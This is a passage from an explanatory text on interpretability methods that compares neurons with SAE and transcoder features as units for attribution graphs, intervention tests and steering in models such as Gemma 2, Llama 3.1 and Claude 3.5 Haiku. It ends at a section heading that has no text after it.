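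Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, compared neurons with SAE features on factual knowledge. They gave Gemma 2 models short statements to complete, such as "The official language of Republic of Ingushetia is", and removed the units that seemed responsible for the answer. They chose the most active features, and selected neurons using an earlier method for locating neurons that store facts. They then measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell relative to its original value. They also scored automatic labels for the units by the correlation between predicted and real activations.

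| Units | Fall in probability, 2B model | Fall in probability, 9B model | Label score, 2B | Label score, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features of the residual stream after the MLP | 85% | 84% | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Features of the MLP | 73% | 78% | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Features of the residual stream after attention | 42% | 55% | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Neurons | 45% | 43% | 0.18 | 0.13 |

The features had much better labels at every site. Their effects on the answer are harder to compare with those of neurons, because the effects also depend on the site. A residual stream feature can carry information from every earlier layer, whereas a neuron carries only what one part of one MLP adds. The MLP features are therefore the closest comparison, and they still had a larger effect than neurons. However, the features taken after attention did slightly worse than neurons in the smaller model.

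The two kinds of removal also weren't equivalent. Chen and colleagues set neurons to zero, but to remove a feature they replaced the whole activation with the SAE's reconstruction, minus that feature. The fall in probability measured for features therefore includes any fall caused by the SAE's reconstruction error. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 60%, the full reconstruction lowers it to 45%, and removing the chosen features lowers it further to 15%. The measured fall would be 75%, although the reconstruction alone would have removed a quarter of the original probability. Adding the error back, as attribution graphs do, would avoid this problem.

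The label scores are the stronger part of the case for features because reconstruction error doesn't affect them. They are rather noisy, since each score comes from only six pieces of text, three of which strongly activate the unit. But the gap between features and neurons is large, and it remained when the researchers compared individual units by rank. The most active features scored about 0.7, while the most active neurons scored below 0.4. A new basis doesn't automatically give such good labels. Independent component analysis, an older method for separating mixed signals, scored 0.29 on the 2B model, half the SAE's 0.58.

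Chen and colleagues also tested how selectively the neurons and features responded. They chose facts about five relations, such as a person's employer or a region's official language, and varied the share of these facts in a set of 2,591 statements. The associated features became more active as the share rose. The neurons were already active when the set contained none of these facts, and their average activation changed little as the share rose.

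They then tried to make the models forget 1,500 invented personal facts by setting some MLP weights to zero. When they chose the weights using features, the models failed to answer reworded questions about those facts roughly 70% of the time, compared with 25% when they used neurons. The models also kept more unrelated knowledge with the feature method. Some of this advantage may come from more precise editing, because the feature method could pick out individual weights while the neuron method removed each chosen neuron's entire output.

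### Testing people on image models

Automatic label scores depend on the language model that writes and tests the labels. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) ran experiments with people instead, collecting 16,835 responses from 481 participants. They studied 80 neurons from each of two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16.

In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine contrasting ones. The participant then chose which of two new images shared the pattern in the activating set. Someone who could see no pattern would be right about half the time. Each participant completed 40 trials, all on neurons or all on learned units. The researchers also added a control for a confound they had found in earlier versions of this task.

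People recognised the patterns of learned units more reliably than those of neurons in all three experiments, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. This is better evidence about human understanding than an automatic score, but Colin and colleagues learned their units with non-negative matrix factorisation rather than an SAE. This method approximates each activation as a sum of learned directions, with no negative numbers in the directions or their strengths, so it couldn't produce the Arabic-script SAE feature described earlier, whose three largest neuron weights were negative. The result makes a similar advantage in language models more plausible, but we can't infer the size of that advantage from it.

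The choice of unit also changed which model looked more interpretable. To see how closely the learned directions followed single neurons, Colin and colleagues gave each direction d in a layer of p neurons the score

(√p − ‖d‖₁ / ‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1)

Here ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of d's entries, and ‖d‖₂ is its length. With four neurons, the score is 1 for a direction that uses only one of them, 0 for a direction that uses all four equally, and 0.6 for (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0).

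ResNet50's directions were spread over more neurons than VGG16's. People found ResNet50's learned units more interpretable than VGG16's, but comparing neurons hid this difference. Comparing two models by their neurons alone may therefore show more about how well each model's concepts line up with its neurons than about how understandable those concepts are.

### A small circuit made of neurons

The best evidence for neurons as units of interpretation comes from a study of subject-verb agreement. Arora and colleagues used unfinished sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have", not "has". They paired each sentence with a version whose subject had the opposite number, here "The secretary near the cars". They chose circuits using 300 pairs for each of four sentence types and tested them on 40 others. The main experiments used the base version of Llama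 3.1 8B.

The researchers rank the units by their estimated effect on the difference between the two verbs' logits, then keep the top ones as the circuit. They test it in two ways. For faithfulness, they set every unit outside the circuit to its average activation and measure how much of the behaviour remains. For completeness, they do this to the units inside the circuit instead and measure what is left. Both measures use the formula

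(result − result with all units ablated) / (full model's result − result with all units ablated)

Suppose a model favours the correct verb by 5 when intact and by 1 with every unit ablated. If keeping only the circuit gives a difference of 4.6, the circuit's faithfulness is 3.6 / 4 = 0.9. If ablating only the circuit gives 1.4, its completeness is 0.4 / 4 = 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. For attribution graphs, by contrast, a higher completeness score is better.

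In one of two changes to earlier comparisons, Arora and colleagues used true neurons instead of MLP output coordinates. This change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The important neurons were also spread more evenly through the model, whereas the important output coordinates were concentrated in the last two layers.

They also replaced the method for estimating each unit's effect. The usual method, Integrated Gradients, moves a unit's activation in small steps from its value on the paired sentence to its value on the original. It measures the output's sensitivity to the unit at each step, then multiplies the average sensitivity by the total change in activation. Ten steps require ten backward passes through the model, and the result can still be noisy.

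Their replacement, RelP, needs only one backward pass. It freezes the attention patterns and normalisation denominators, as attribution graphs do, and also freezes the nonlinear part of SiLU. The product in a gated MLP needs one more correction. Suppose the frozen part is 1 and the two projections are 2 and 3, so the neuron's activation is 6. Raising the whole input by 1% raises both projections by 1% and the activation by about 2%, so multiplying the input by its gradient would give 12, twice the activation. RelP halves the gradient, which gives 6. Without this correction, a path through ten gated MLPs would look about a thousand times too important.

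With Integrated Gradients, the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than the SAE circuits. With RelP, they were about as small as the circuits from SAEs trained on the MLP output, and about 200 neurons, counted once per token position, gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. The researchers used RelP only to choose the units and tested the circuits on the original model, so errors in RelP's approximation couldn't inflate the scores.

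The result held up fairly well in other settings. Neuron circuits were also small when the researchers chose them without using the paired sentences. On Gemma 2 2B and 9B, circuits again needed far fewer neurons than MLP outputs, and neurons came close to SAEs of two widths. RelP's advantage as a general method is less certain, because its average score only tied with that of a simpler gradient method on a separate benchmark of larger components, such as whole attention heads.

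The comparison may even have favoured SAEs. Unlike a neuron circuit, an SAE circuit could include an error term as a unit if its estimated effect was large enough. An error term can contain thousands of coordinates that no feature explains, so an SAE circuit might be small and faithful partly because it includes units nobody can interpret. But the comparison did not include transcoders, so it doesn't show that neurons would match the features used in most attribution graphs.

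### The Dallas question in neurons

Grammatical agreement depends on one property, so Arora and colleagues also tried the Dallas question, which requires an intermediate fact. They kept neurons whose estimated contribution was at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the five most likely next tokens. This left the 257 neurons described earlier, which they sorted by hand into six groups. The groups match the categories in the original CLT graph, although that graph came from Claude 3.5 Haiku and theirs came from Llama.

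The researchers tested each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. Every group except "state" changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model still named a state capital, but of another state, as expected if these neurons determine which state the model uses and others cause it to name a capital. The researchers picked one multiplier for each group, so the test shows only that a group can change the answer at some strength.

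The neuron-based explanation also uses groups rather than single neurons. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the other to various places in Texas. One of the "say Austin" neurons has a label about words ending in "un". Nobody would infer "Dallas" or "Austin" from these labels alone. The groups make sense because a person knew the question and saw which neurons contributed to the answer. Grouping features into supernodes takes the same kind of judgement, so using neurons removes the need to train a dictionary but not the need to group them.

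### Why the results are compatible

The best basis can depend on whether the goal is a small circuit, readable units or a good reconstruction, as the earlier example with two neurons and three concepts shows. In that example, concept A produced the activations (1, 0), B produced (0, 1) and C produced (0.6, 0.8).

Suppose a task uses only A and B, and the model must choose a different word for each. Two neurons are enough to control the answer, and so are two features. Neuron 2 also responds to C, but this doesn't affect the result because C never occurs in the task. However, someone who labels neuron 2 from general text will find examples of both B and C, so the label will be vague or wrong. The neuron circuit is therefore as small as the feature circuit but harder to interpret.

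Reconstruction accuracy depends on which neurons one keeps. Both neurons together reproduce every activation exactly, including C at half strength, which the toy SAE missed. But a threshold of 0.7 removes the first coordinate of full-strength C, leaving (0, 0.8), while the SAE reconstructs full-strength C perfectly. Features can therefore reconstruct an activation more accurately than thresholded neurons, even though the full set of neurons has no error.

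The same thing probably happens with subject-verb agreement. A neuron that responds to plural nouns and to several unrelated things can be very useful on these sentences, because the unrelated things hardly ever appear in them. Mean ablation also makes the task easier for a small circuit. The neurons outside the circuit are held at their average activations, which can still signal that a verb should come next, so the circuit mostly has to supply whether the subject is singular or plural. The attention heads also keep working, because the circuit consists only of MLP neurons. So the finding that 200 neurons are enough doesn't mean they do everything the model needs to produce the right verb.

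A small circuit can also be hard to read. Arora and colleagues selected connections as well as neurons, starting from the top 1,000 neurons, and needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Newer architectures may explain some of the remaining disagreement. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated MLPs, which the model in *Towards Monosemanticity* lacked, may let models represent more features without making their neurons less sparse. This is plausible, but Gemma 2 also has gated MLPs, and its neurons still had poor labels in the study of factual knowledge. Newer architectures may therefore make neurons better for building circuits without making them much easier to label.

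### Adding two numbers

Addition is a useful second case because researchers can check a unit on every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. Ameisen and colleagues used CLT features to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=". One route in the graph works out the last digit, while another estimates the size of the sum. The last-digit route includes the "_6 + _9" feature, which the researchers first mislabelled as "the sum ends in 5".

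Neurons can play similar roles. According to Arora and colleagues, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin and colleagues, 2025) had already reported such neurons. Its subtitle describes the model's method as "a bag of heuristics", meaning that the model combines many simple rules, each of which helps with some problems, instead of carrying out one general procedure.

Arora and colleagues then tested whether such neurons contribute to Llama's answers. They estimated the contribution of each neuron in their circuits on all 10,000 problems and measured how well this separated sums with a given last digit from the rest. Their score, AUROC, is the probability that the neuron contributes more on a random problem whose sum has that last digit than on a random problem whose sum doesn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. A score near 0 is as informative as one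 near 1, because the neuron consistently contributes less when the sum has that last digit.

They found at least one neuron with a score of 0.9 or more for each of the ten digits. As a check, they looked for neurons that track the remainder after dividing the sum by numbers other than 10. For 3, 7 and 9, which have no special connection with decimal digits, all scores stayed between 0.4 and 0.6. The last-digit neurons are therefore unlikely to be chance patterns from searching through many neurons. The neurons for the tens digit were noisier, and may track the approximate size of the sum instead.

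The automatic labels would have given little hint of any of this:

| Neuron | What its automatic label describes | Property of the sum | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| L21/N10677− | The word "and" before lists | Ends in 1 | 0.999 |
| L28/N10278− | Numerical information | Ends in 5 | 0.995 |
| L28/N10436− | Years ending in 7 | Ends in 7 | 0.990 |
| L24/N8034+ | History related to Lyndon B. Johnson | Tens digit is 6 | 0.882 |

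The last two labels are more sensible than they look. Johnson was president in the 1960s, so a neuron that responds to a 6 in the tens place could easily activate on text about him. The labels describe where these digits often appear in ordinary text, while the addition problems show what the neurons contribute to arithmetic.

Learned features don't solve this labelling problem. Patel and colleagues ran their automatic grouping method on transcoder features from Gemma 2 2B for about 200 addition problems. Only 12 of the 1,885 groups had names that described an arithmetic mechanism. Most named digits and symbols in the prompt, or numbers in general, which doesn't explain how the model adds. The groups were still coherent, since a language model could match features to them 87% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

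Plotting a unit's activity or contribution for every addition problem works much better, for both neurons and learned features. With the first number on one axis and the second on the other, a unit that tracks the last digit of the sum produces diagonal lines, while the "_6 + _9" feature produces a grid of separate points.

The neuron study doesn't show whether Llama also has "_6 + _9" neurons. A neuron that contributes only when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 would contribute on a fifth of the problems whose sum ends in 5, so its AUROC for that digit would be only 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. Arora and colleagues list only neurons that score at least 0.8 or at most 0.2, so their search would miss it. The CLT graph and the neuron study both identify units for the last digit of the sum, but they don't yet allow a direct comparison of how the models calculate it.

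### The same grouping method on both

An appendix to Patel and colleagues' paper comes closer to a like-for-like comparison. For their 100 questions about capitals, they built graphs for Gemma 2 2B from neurons and from per-layer transcoder features, then used the same language model to describe and group both kinds of unit. To make the comparison fair, they collected examples for the neurons from the same kind of text and described positive and negative activations separately.

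| Average per graph | Neurons | Transcoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Units in the graph | 148.1 | 44.6 |
| Units placed in a group | 32.1 | 26.8 |
| Share placed in a group | 21.6% | 60.2% |

Patel and colleagues suggest that many neurons don't represent a clean concept. This is probably part of the explanation, but the percentages exaggerate the difference. The researchers deliberately kept more neurons than features so that similar numbers of each would end up in groups. The extra neurons had smaller estimated effects, so fewer of them were likely to be relevant to the question. A fairer test would compare the share of the total effect that each method places in groups.

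The researchers' examples are more worrying for neurons. On "The capital of the state containing Burlington is", the neuron graph lacked the Vermont group that the transcoder graph had. Its absence would hide the step the researchers were looking for. On a similar question about Wilmington, whose state capital is Dover, the neuron graph lacked groups for Philadelphia and New Jersey. But the researchers don't report how often the neuron graphs found the intermediate state or country, so these examples can't be compared with the 97% success rate for transcoder features.

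The missing group also doesn't mean that Gemma answered without using Vermont. The information may have been spread over neurons whose separate descriptions didn't mention the state, or carried by neurons that the researchers had pruned. For this reason, grouping by description is likely to work especially poorly for neurons. A method that groups neurons by their effects might have found a Vermont group.

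### Choosing a basis

Neurons are a good starting point when no suitable dictionary exists, or when someone wants to compare versions of a model during training without fitting a new dictionary to each one. They also suit questions about how few parts of a model can control a narrow behaviour. Interpreting neurons will probably require more time reading examples, and a neuron that matters on one task may not have the same meaning elsewhere.

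Learned features are usually the better choice for reading a graph or finding a concept in varied text. If the model already has public transcoders, it makes sense to try them first, since features do better on both the label scores and the grouping results. It is then as important to check the error nodes as the labels, because a tidy set of features may account for only part of the answer.

When an important claim depends on an intermediate step such as Texas or Vermont, it's worth tracing the same prompts in both bases. The comparison should use true neurons, the same method for estimating effects, and the same treatment of everything outside the circuit. If only one basis shows the step, the researcher should next check whether the other graph pruned the relevant units or left them in an error node.

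## Testing each unit by intervention

When an explanation of a model's answer based on neurons differs from one based on learned features, researchers can change the units inside the model and check which explanation predicts the result. This test is more convincing if the edit changes little else and the result could have come out differently.

### What each edit changes

Researchers intervene on a neuron by replacing its activation with zero, its average or a multiple of its original value, then running the later layers. The edit has no reconstruction error, but it affects every concept the neuron helps represent. In the earlier example with two neurons, setting neuron 2 to zero removes B, but it also reduces C from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.6, 0). If the model's answer changes, the researcher can't tell whether the answer depended on B or C.

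An edit to an SAE feature changes the activation vector along one direction, which usually involves many neurons. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, use a common procedure. They encode the activation x, calculate the reconstruction error, change one feature's activation from f to a chosen value α, decode the result and add the error back. The other features and the error cancel out, which leaves

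x′ = x + (α − f)d

where d is the feature's decoder direction. If the feature was active at 3 and α is 10, the edit adds 7d. Some researchers skip the encoder and simply add αd, which gives the same result only if the feature was inactive.

Because the error stays in place, the imperfect reconstruction doesn't affect the result, whereas it did in Chen and colleagues' study of factual knowledge. But the feature's activation can still be wrong. When A and C occurred together, the toy SAE gave feature C an activation of 4 instead of 1. Setting that feature to zero subtracts 4 × (0.6, 0.8) from (1.6, 0.8), which leaves (−0.8, −2.4). Removing C correctly would leave (1, 0). Much of any large change in the model's output would therefore come from subtracting too much.

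For a supernode, researchers usually multiply the activations of all its members by the same factor M. If all the members write to the same place, the total change is

(M − 1)(a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …)

where aᵢ is the activation of member i and dᵢ is its decoder direction. In a real graph, the members may write to several layers and token positions. The edit can also be much larger than the label suggests. The eight supernodes in Birardi and Paulo's automatic Dallas graph had an average of 57 features each.

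### Patching features that write to several layers

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) feature writes to many layers, so researchers who intervene on one have to decide where to apply the change. Ameisen and colleagues warn that adding the feature's decoder direction at each layer as the model runs can count its effect twice.

Suppose a feature writes 1 to the MLP output at layer 2 and 0.5 in the same direction at layer 3. Suppose also that in the original model, layer 3 produces its 0.5 in response to the 1 from layer 2. If we add 1 at layer 2, layer 3 will produce an extra 0.5 by itself. If we also add the feature's 0.5, the change at layer 3 is 1 instead of 0.5, and the total across both layers is 2 instead of 1.5. The excess can grow considerably over more layers.

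Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a method they call constrained patching:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. They choose a range of layers. For each layer in the range, they calculate how the feature's new activation would change the MLP output, and add that change to the recorded output.
3. They run the model again with the MLP outputs in the range held at these new values and the attention patterns held at their recorded values.
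4. They let the MLPs after the range respond normally, and measure the later features and the model's output.

In the example, a range covering layers 2 and 3 adds exactly 1 and 0.5, because the MLP at layer 3 can't respond to the change at layer 2.

No single range of layers captures a feature's whole effect. If the range ends early, it leaves out what the feature writes to later layers. If it ends late, it may include the features that should respond, and the fixed MLP outputs will stop their response from reaching the rest of the model. In the acronym example, the "Analytics" features mostly affect the answer "DAG" through features in layer 13 and beyond, such as "say _A". The researchers therefore expected the effect of suppressing the "Analytics" features to level off before layer 13 and to shrink if the range ended later.

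Iterative patching lets features inside the range respond:

1. The researchers change the feature and calculate its new contribution to the residual stream.
2. They use the CLT's encoder to recompute the features that read from the changed stream.
3. They decode those features and repeat the process at each layer up to the end of the range.
4. They put the resulting residual stream back into the original model and let it continue.

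Iterative patching includes knock-on effects within the range of patched layers, but the CLT calculates them, so they may differ from what the original model would do. Errors can also build up through repeated encoding and decoding. Ameisen and colleagues consider constrained patching better for testing a graph. The circuit-tracer library from Hanna and colleagues uses iterative patching by default, but also offers constrained patching and a version for direct effects only. Its users specify a feature's layer, token position, index and new value. A paper that reports only these four settings omits the patching method, which could change the result.

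### Results that are nearly guaranteed

Some interventions are almost certain to agree with the graph. In the earlier numerical example, the "Texas" feature supplied 4.8 of the 6.4 entering the "say Austin" feature. If researchers set "Texas" to zero with attention frozen and end the intervention range just before "say Austin", that feature's input must fall by about 4.8, because this repeats the calculation that produced the edge. The "say Austin" feature will turn off, but this is very little evidence that the graph describes the original model correctly.

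Effects further along the chain are a better test. If feature A activates B, B activates C, and C raises the logit for a token, then suppressing A will lower B almost automatically. Whether C and the token's logit also fall depends on how the original model's later layers respond. Lindsey and colleagues note that they might not, because mechanisms missing from the graph may outweigh the predicted effect, or the indirect path may exist only in the replacement model. They regard the effect on the original model's output as the most important evidence, partly because the patching method doesn't distort it in the same way.

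A graph can also predict where an intervention will have little effect. Ameisen and colleagues tested the two routes to "basketball" in the Michael Jordan graph by suppressing the "Michael Jordan" and "sport" supernodes separately. Each intervention greatly reduced the logit for "basketball" but had a comparatively small effect on the other supernode. This is good evidence for two parallel routes, since general damage to the model would probably have affected both supernodes.

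Arithmetic allows more exact predictions. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6 in "36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku's output was 98, with high confidence. The tens digit was still correct, and the last digit matched that of 9+9. But when they suppressed the features for the final 9, the output was 91, not the 92 that 6+6 would predict. Ameisen and colleagues therefore warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. The interventions still support a separate route for the last digit, because suppressing that route left the features for the size of the sum mostly intact.

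### How well graphs predict the effects

These case studies could be unusually successful examples, so Ameisen and colleagues also tested every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. They set each feature to zero and measured how much downstream features changed. The Spearman correlation between the influence shown in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings, with 1 meaning the same order and 0 meaning no relationship.

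A correlation of 0.72 suggests that graphs are fairly good at showing which features affect each other, but two choices made the test easier. The researchers applied each change over the feature's own layer and the next two, with attention frozen, so agreement was nearly guaranteed for some of the pairs. They also ignored whether an effect was positive or negative, because influence in the graph has no sign, so a feature could count as correctly predicted even if its effect was the opposite of what was expected.

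The figure of 0.72 also measures features' effects on each other, not on the answer. In a separate test on 20 prompts, the researchers measured how much removing each feature changed the model's output probabilities. Influence through all paths predicted this change better than direct edges did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation did. This supports using influence to decide which nodes to keep in a graph.

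To measure mechanistic faithfulness, the researchers made the same change at one token position in the local replacement model and the original model, then compared the effects at each later layer. Some changes were in random directions, some were in the direction of a feature's encoder weights, and others came from altering an earlier feature. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised mean squared error of about 0.4.

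These two figures describe roughly the same discrepancy. If the replacement model's effect and the real one both have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.8, they point about 37 degrees apart, and the squared error is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4. The replacement model therefore gets the general direction right but makes a substantial error after only one layer.

The errors compounded over later layers. The direction of the effect became gradually less accurate, while its size could become completely wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this happens because the local replacement model freezes normalisation, so normalisation can't rescale a residual stream that the change has made larger or smaller.

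Switching to per-layer transcoders would not solve the problem. They were about as accurate in direction, and although their normalised error was lower one layer after the change, it grew slightly faster over several layers in the largest ones.

Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their predictions are reasonably good for a few layers after a change and much worse many layers later. The case studies probably still succeed because they test rough predictions. A graph can correctly predict that suppressing "Texas" will make "Austin" less likely even if the sizes of some intermediate effects are wrong. Someone who wants to know how much less likely "Austin" will become should measure it in the original model.

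### Ways to get a result too easily

Researchers often have to push a unit well beyond its normal range to change the model's answer. In the acronym study, Ameisen and colleagues multiplied the activations in each supernode by −1. For "say _A", this had only a minor effect on the answer, so they also tried −5, which had a larger one. The effect at −1 was minor partly because "say _A" contains one feature, while "say D_" contains six.

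The combined effect of factor and group size can be large. Suppose every feature contributes 1 to the same logit:

| Intervention | Change in the logit |
|---|---|
| Set one feature to zero | −1 |
| Multiply one feature by −1 | −2 |
| Multiply one feature by −5 | −6 |
| Set six features to zero | −6 |
| Multiply six features by −1 | −12 |

A supernode may contain only some of the features that do a job, so setting them to zero would remove only part of the mechanism. A large negative factor can compensate for the missing part. But CLT features are never negative when the model runs normally, so a factor of −5 creates a state that doesn't otherwise occur. If the answer changes only at −5, the feature's direction can affect the answer, but its normal activation may contribute very little.

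The choice of layer can also make an effect look stronger. For each supernode in the acronym study, the researchers ended the intervention range at the layer that most reduced the logit. Suppose four choices of end layer change the logit by −0.2, +0.1, −0.9 and +0.3. Reporting only −0.9 would make an inconsistent effect look like clear evidence of suppression. Ameisen and colleagues list choosing the strongest layer among the reasons their validation is coarse.

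A matched control gives an unrelated set of units the same advantages. These controls address the three problems:

| Choice that can exaggerate the result | Control |
|---|---|
| A strong steering factor | Change other active features by the same total amount, and also report the result of setting the chosen features to zero |
| The layer with the largest effect | Repeat the search over layers for the control, or choose the layer on separate prompts |
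| A large group | Use random groups with the same number of features in each layer, and related features left out of the original group |

It's better for a random-feature control to match the original edit's layers, token positions and the length of the vector added to the residual stream, as well as the number of features. Five random features with weak activations would change the model much less than five strong ones, even if both sets were scaled by the same factor. Birardi and Paulo's influence-matched baseline would also be useful.

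Changing the token position provides another strong control, since the features and factor stay the same. In a study of rhyming, Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The graph suggested that the model had already considered "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break. The researchers suppressed the features for those two words and activated one for "green", repeating the edit at different tokens. Only the edit at the line break affected the final word. If the edit had worked merely by disrupting the model, it should also have had some effect at other positions.

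### Swapping Texas for California

The best-known supernode intervention tests whether Haiku identifies Texas before answering the Dallas question. Lindsey and colleagues chose the supernodes and their labels before measuring any effects, so they couldn't adjust the groups to fit the results.

They first suppressed one supernode at a time. Suppressing "Dallas" reduced the activation of "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital". Suppressing "capital" reduced "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. Haiku's answers also changed in sensible ways. With "Dallas" suppressed, it named the capitals of other states, and with "say a capital" suppressed, it gave answers that weren't capitals.

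They then replaced one state with another:

1. They drew a graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and found a group of California features where the original graph had Texas features.
2. They returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas group and activated the California group.
3. Haiku answered "Sacramento", the capital of California.

This result is much stronger evidence than a fall in the probability of "Austin", which many kinds of damage could cause. Damage would be very unlikely to make Haiku name the capital of the state the researchers had chosen, and a memorised link between Dallas and Austin wouldn't explain that answer either. The swap shows that these groups can together determine which state's capital Haiku names, and that the California features work in a prompt about a different city.

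Alternatively, the California features might directly promote the word "Sacramento", whatever the question. Researchers could test this by making the same swap in a prompt that asks for the largest city in the state containing Dallas. If the features represent California, the answer should change from "Houston" to "Los Angeles". If it changes to "Sacramento", the label "California" is misleading.

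The swap doesn't show which members of the groups are necessary. Suppose the California group has ten features, of which three identify the state and seven respond to other things about the west coast. Activating all ten could produce "Sacramento" even if most of them contribute nothing. One could check by repeating the swap with each feature alone and with each feature left out. Leaving out one at a time isn't enough, because if two features have the same effect, removing either one may change nothing. Testing different halves of the group would help find such cases.

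Replacing the Texas features with California ones also doesn't show how much Haiku normally relies on the Texas step. The graph includes a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin", and a strong enough California signal could outweigh it. Setting the Texas features to zero without adding California would better show how much the direct route can do. Even then, some information about Texas might remain in the error nodes.

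Lindsey and colleagues tried other replacements and found that those whose features didn't represent a US state needed a stronger activation to change the answer. They suggest that such features may fit less naturally into the mechanism for this prompt. That seems plausible, but the new features could also have had weaker decoder directions, or the group could have been incomplete. Comparing replacements at the same total change would help to rule out these explanations.

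*Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) reports similar results for Gemma 2 2B on the Neuronpedia website. Suppressing "Texas" changed the answer to "Albany", the capital of New York, while suppressing "capital" changed it to "Texas". Adding a California feature that wasn't in the graph produced "Sacramento". Lin calls the suppression results strong evidence but not proof.

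The same pattern appears in a second model, which is encouraging. But Lin advises users to look for features to add in later layers, where a feature is more likely to promote a particular word directly. Anyone repeating the California test should therefore check the added feature's logit weights. If "Sacramento" is near the top, the intervention may bypass the step it was meant to test.

### Comparing SAE features with supervised directions

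Researchers also use interventions to control what a model writes, and here they can compare SAE features with directions learned from labelled examples. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared them on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 500 concepts for each of four layers, taken from the labels of existing SAE features. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 training examples that contained it, and Gemma wrote 72 that didn't.

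They then asked Gemma to follow ordinary instructions while they steered it towards a concept. A language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a response with a zero on any of them scored zero overall. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 would give 1.5.

The researchers tried 14 steering strengths for each concept. They used half of the instructions to pick the best strength and the other half to test it, which prevents the selection from inflating the score. These were the average results, along with how well each method detected the concept in text:

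| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Steering (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | – | 0.62 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.70 | 0.17 |
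| SAE feature that best detects the concept in the training text | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.10 |

The SAE features were worse at steering than a simple difference between averages but better than the linear probe. Using labelled text to choose the feature greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. The probe was among the best detectors and one of the worst at steering. A direction that reliably detects a concept may therefore be a poor way to make the model express it.

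An SAE feature can contribute to one answer even if steering with it can't make a whole response mention a concept and still read well, so these scores don't show that SAE features misrepresent how the model works. Prompting had the highest steering score but doesn't explain the model's internal units. The results matter most to someone who already knows which concept they want to control and can collect examples of it. Wu and colleagues attribute the SAE results at least partly to poor automatic labels.

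Two later studies tested whether choosing better features would help. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, ranked features by an output score, which measures how well a feature's effect on the output matches the tokens its decoder direction should promote. Removing low-scoring features raised average success at producing text related to the remaining features' concepts. The paper compared this with removing random sets of the same size, which controls well for the number of features. However, the selection and the test both favor features that promote the expected words, so the result doesn't show that these features also represent the concept when the model reads it.

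Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic labels with tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. They looked for features active on posts with a particular tag, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches on each site after filtering. They chose each feature's steering strength using one set of responses and tested it on another. On several sites, the steering scores were close to the LoRA score from *AxBench*, but still below prompting. Randomly chosen features with their original labels scored about as poorly as in *AxBench*.

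This is good evidence that some SAE features steer much better than the original comparison suggested. But Jørgensen and Hansen tested selected features, whereas *AxBench* sampled concepts from the whole dictionary, so the typical feature may still steer badly. In addition, the LoRA score came from the original *AxBench* concepts, and the new tags may have been easier, since prompting also improved with them.

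Choosing a strength for each feature probably doesn't explain the improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen describe *AxBench* as using one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues report that they also chose it separately for each concept. The improvement more likely came from better matches between features and labels. The features remained fairly effective even when Jørgensen and Hansen stopped filtering by output score, so a label based on carefully chosen text can be a useful guide to a feature's effect.

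A single feature may also be too small a unit. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing only the features with the highest statistical scores did not give the best steering. Other features whose directions were similar to a linear probe's often worked about as well, and the researchers suggest that feature splitting had divided the concept among them. This supports steering several related features together, but the group needs the same controls for size and strength as a supernode.

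Failure to steer a feature can be misleading as well. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) measured how strongly researchers had to push features in Gemma 2 9B before the output responded. At layer 20, 2.7% of the features produced no response anywhere in the tested range, compared with 46% at layer 36. These percentages exclude features that had very little effect on the output at a reference strength. A test at one fixed strength could therefore make many late-layer features look irrelevant when they only need a stronger push.

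## Making claims about other prompts and about what is absent

Swapping Texas for California shows what some features do on one prompt. Researchers often want to claim more, for example that the model works the same way on other prompts, or that a concept with no node in the graph is one the model doesn't use. A single attribution graph is weak evidence for either claim, and each kind of unit can lead to different mistakes.

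### Finding the same unit on another prompt

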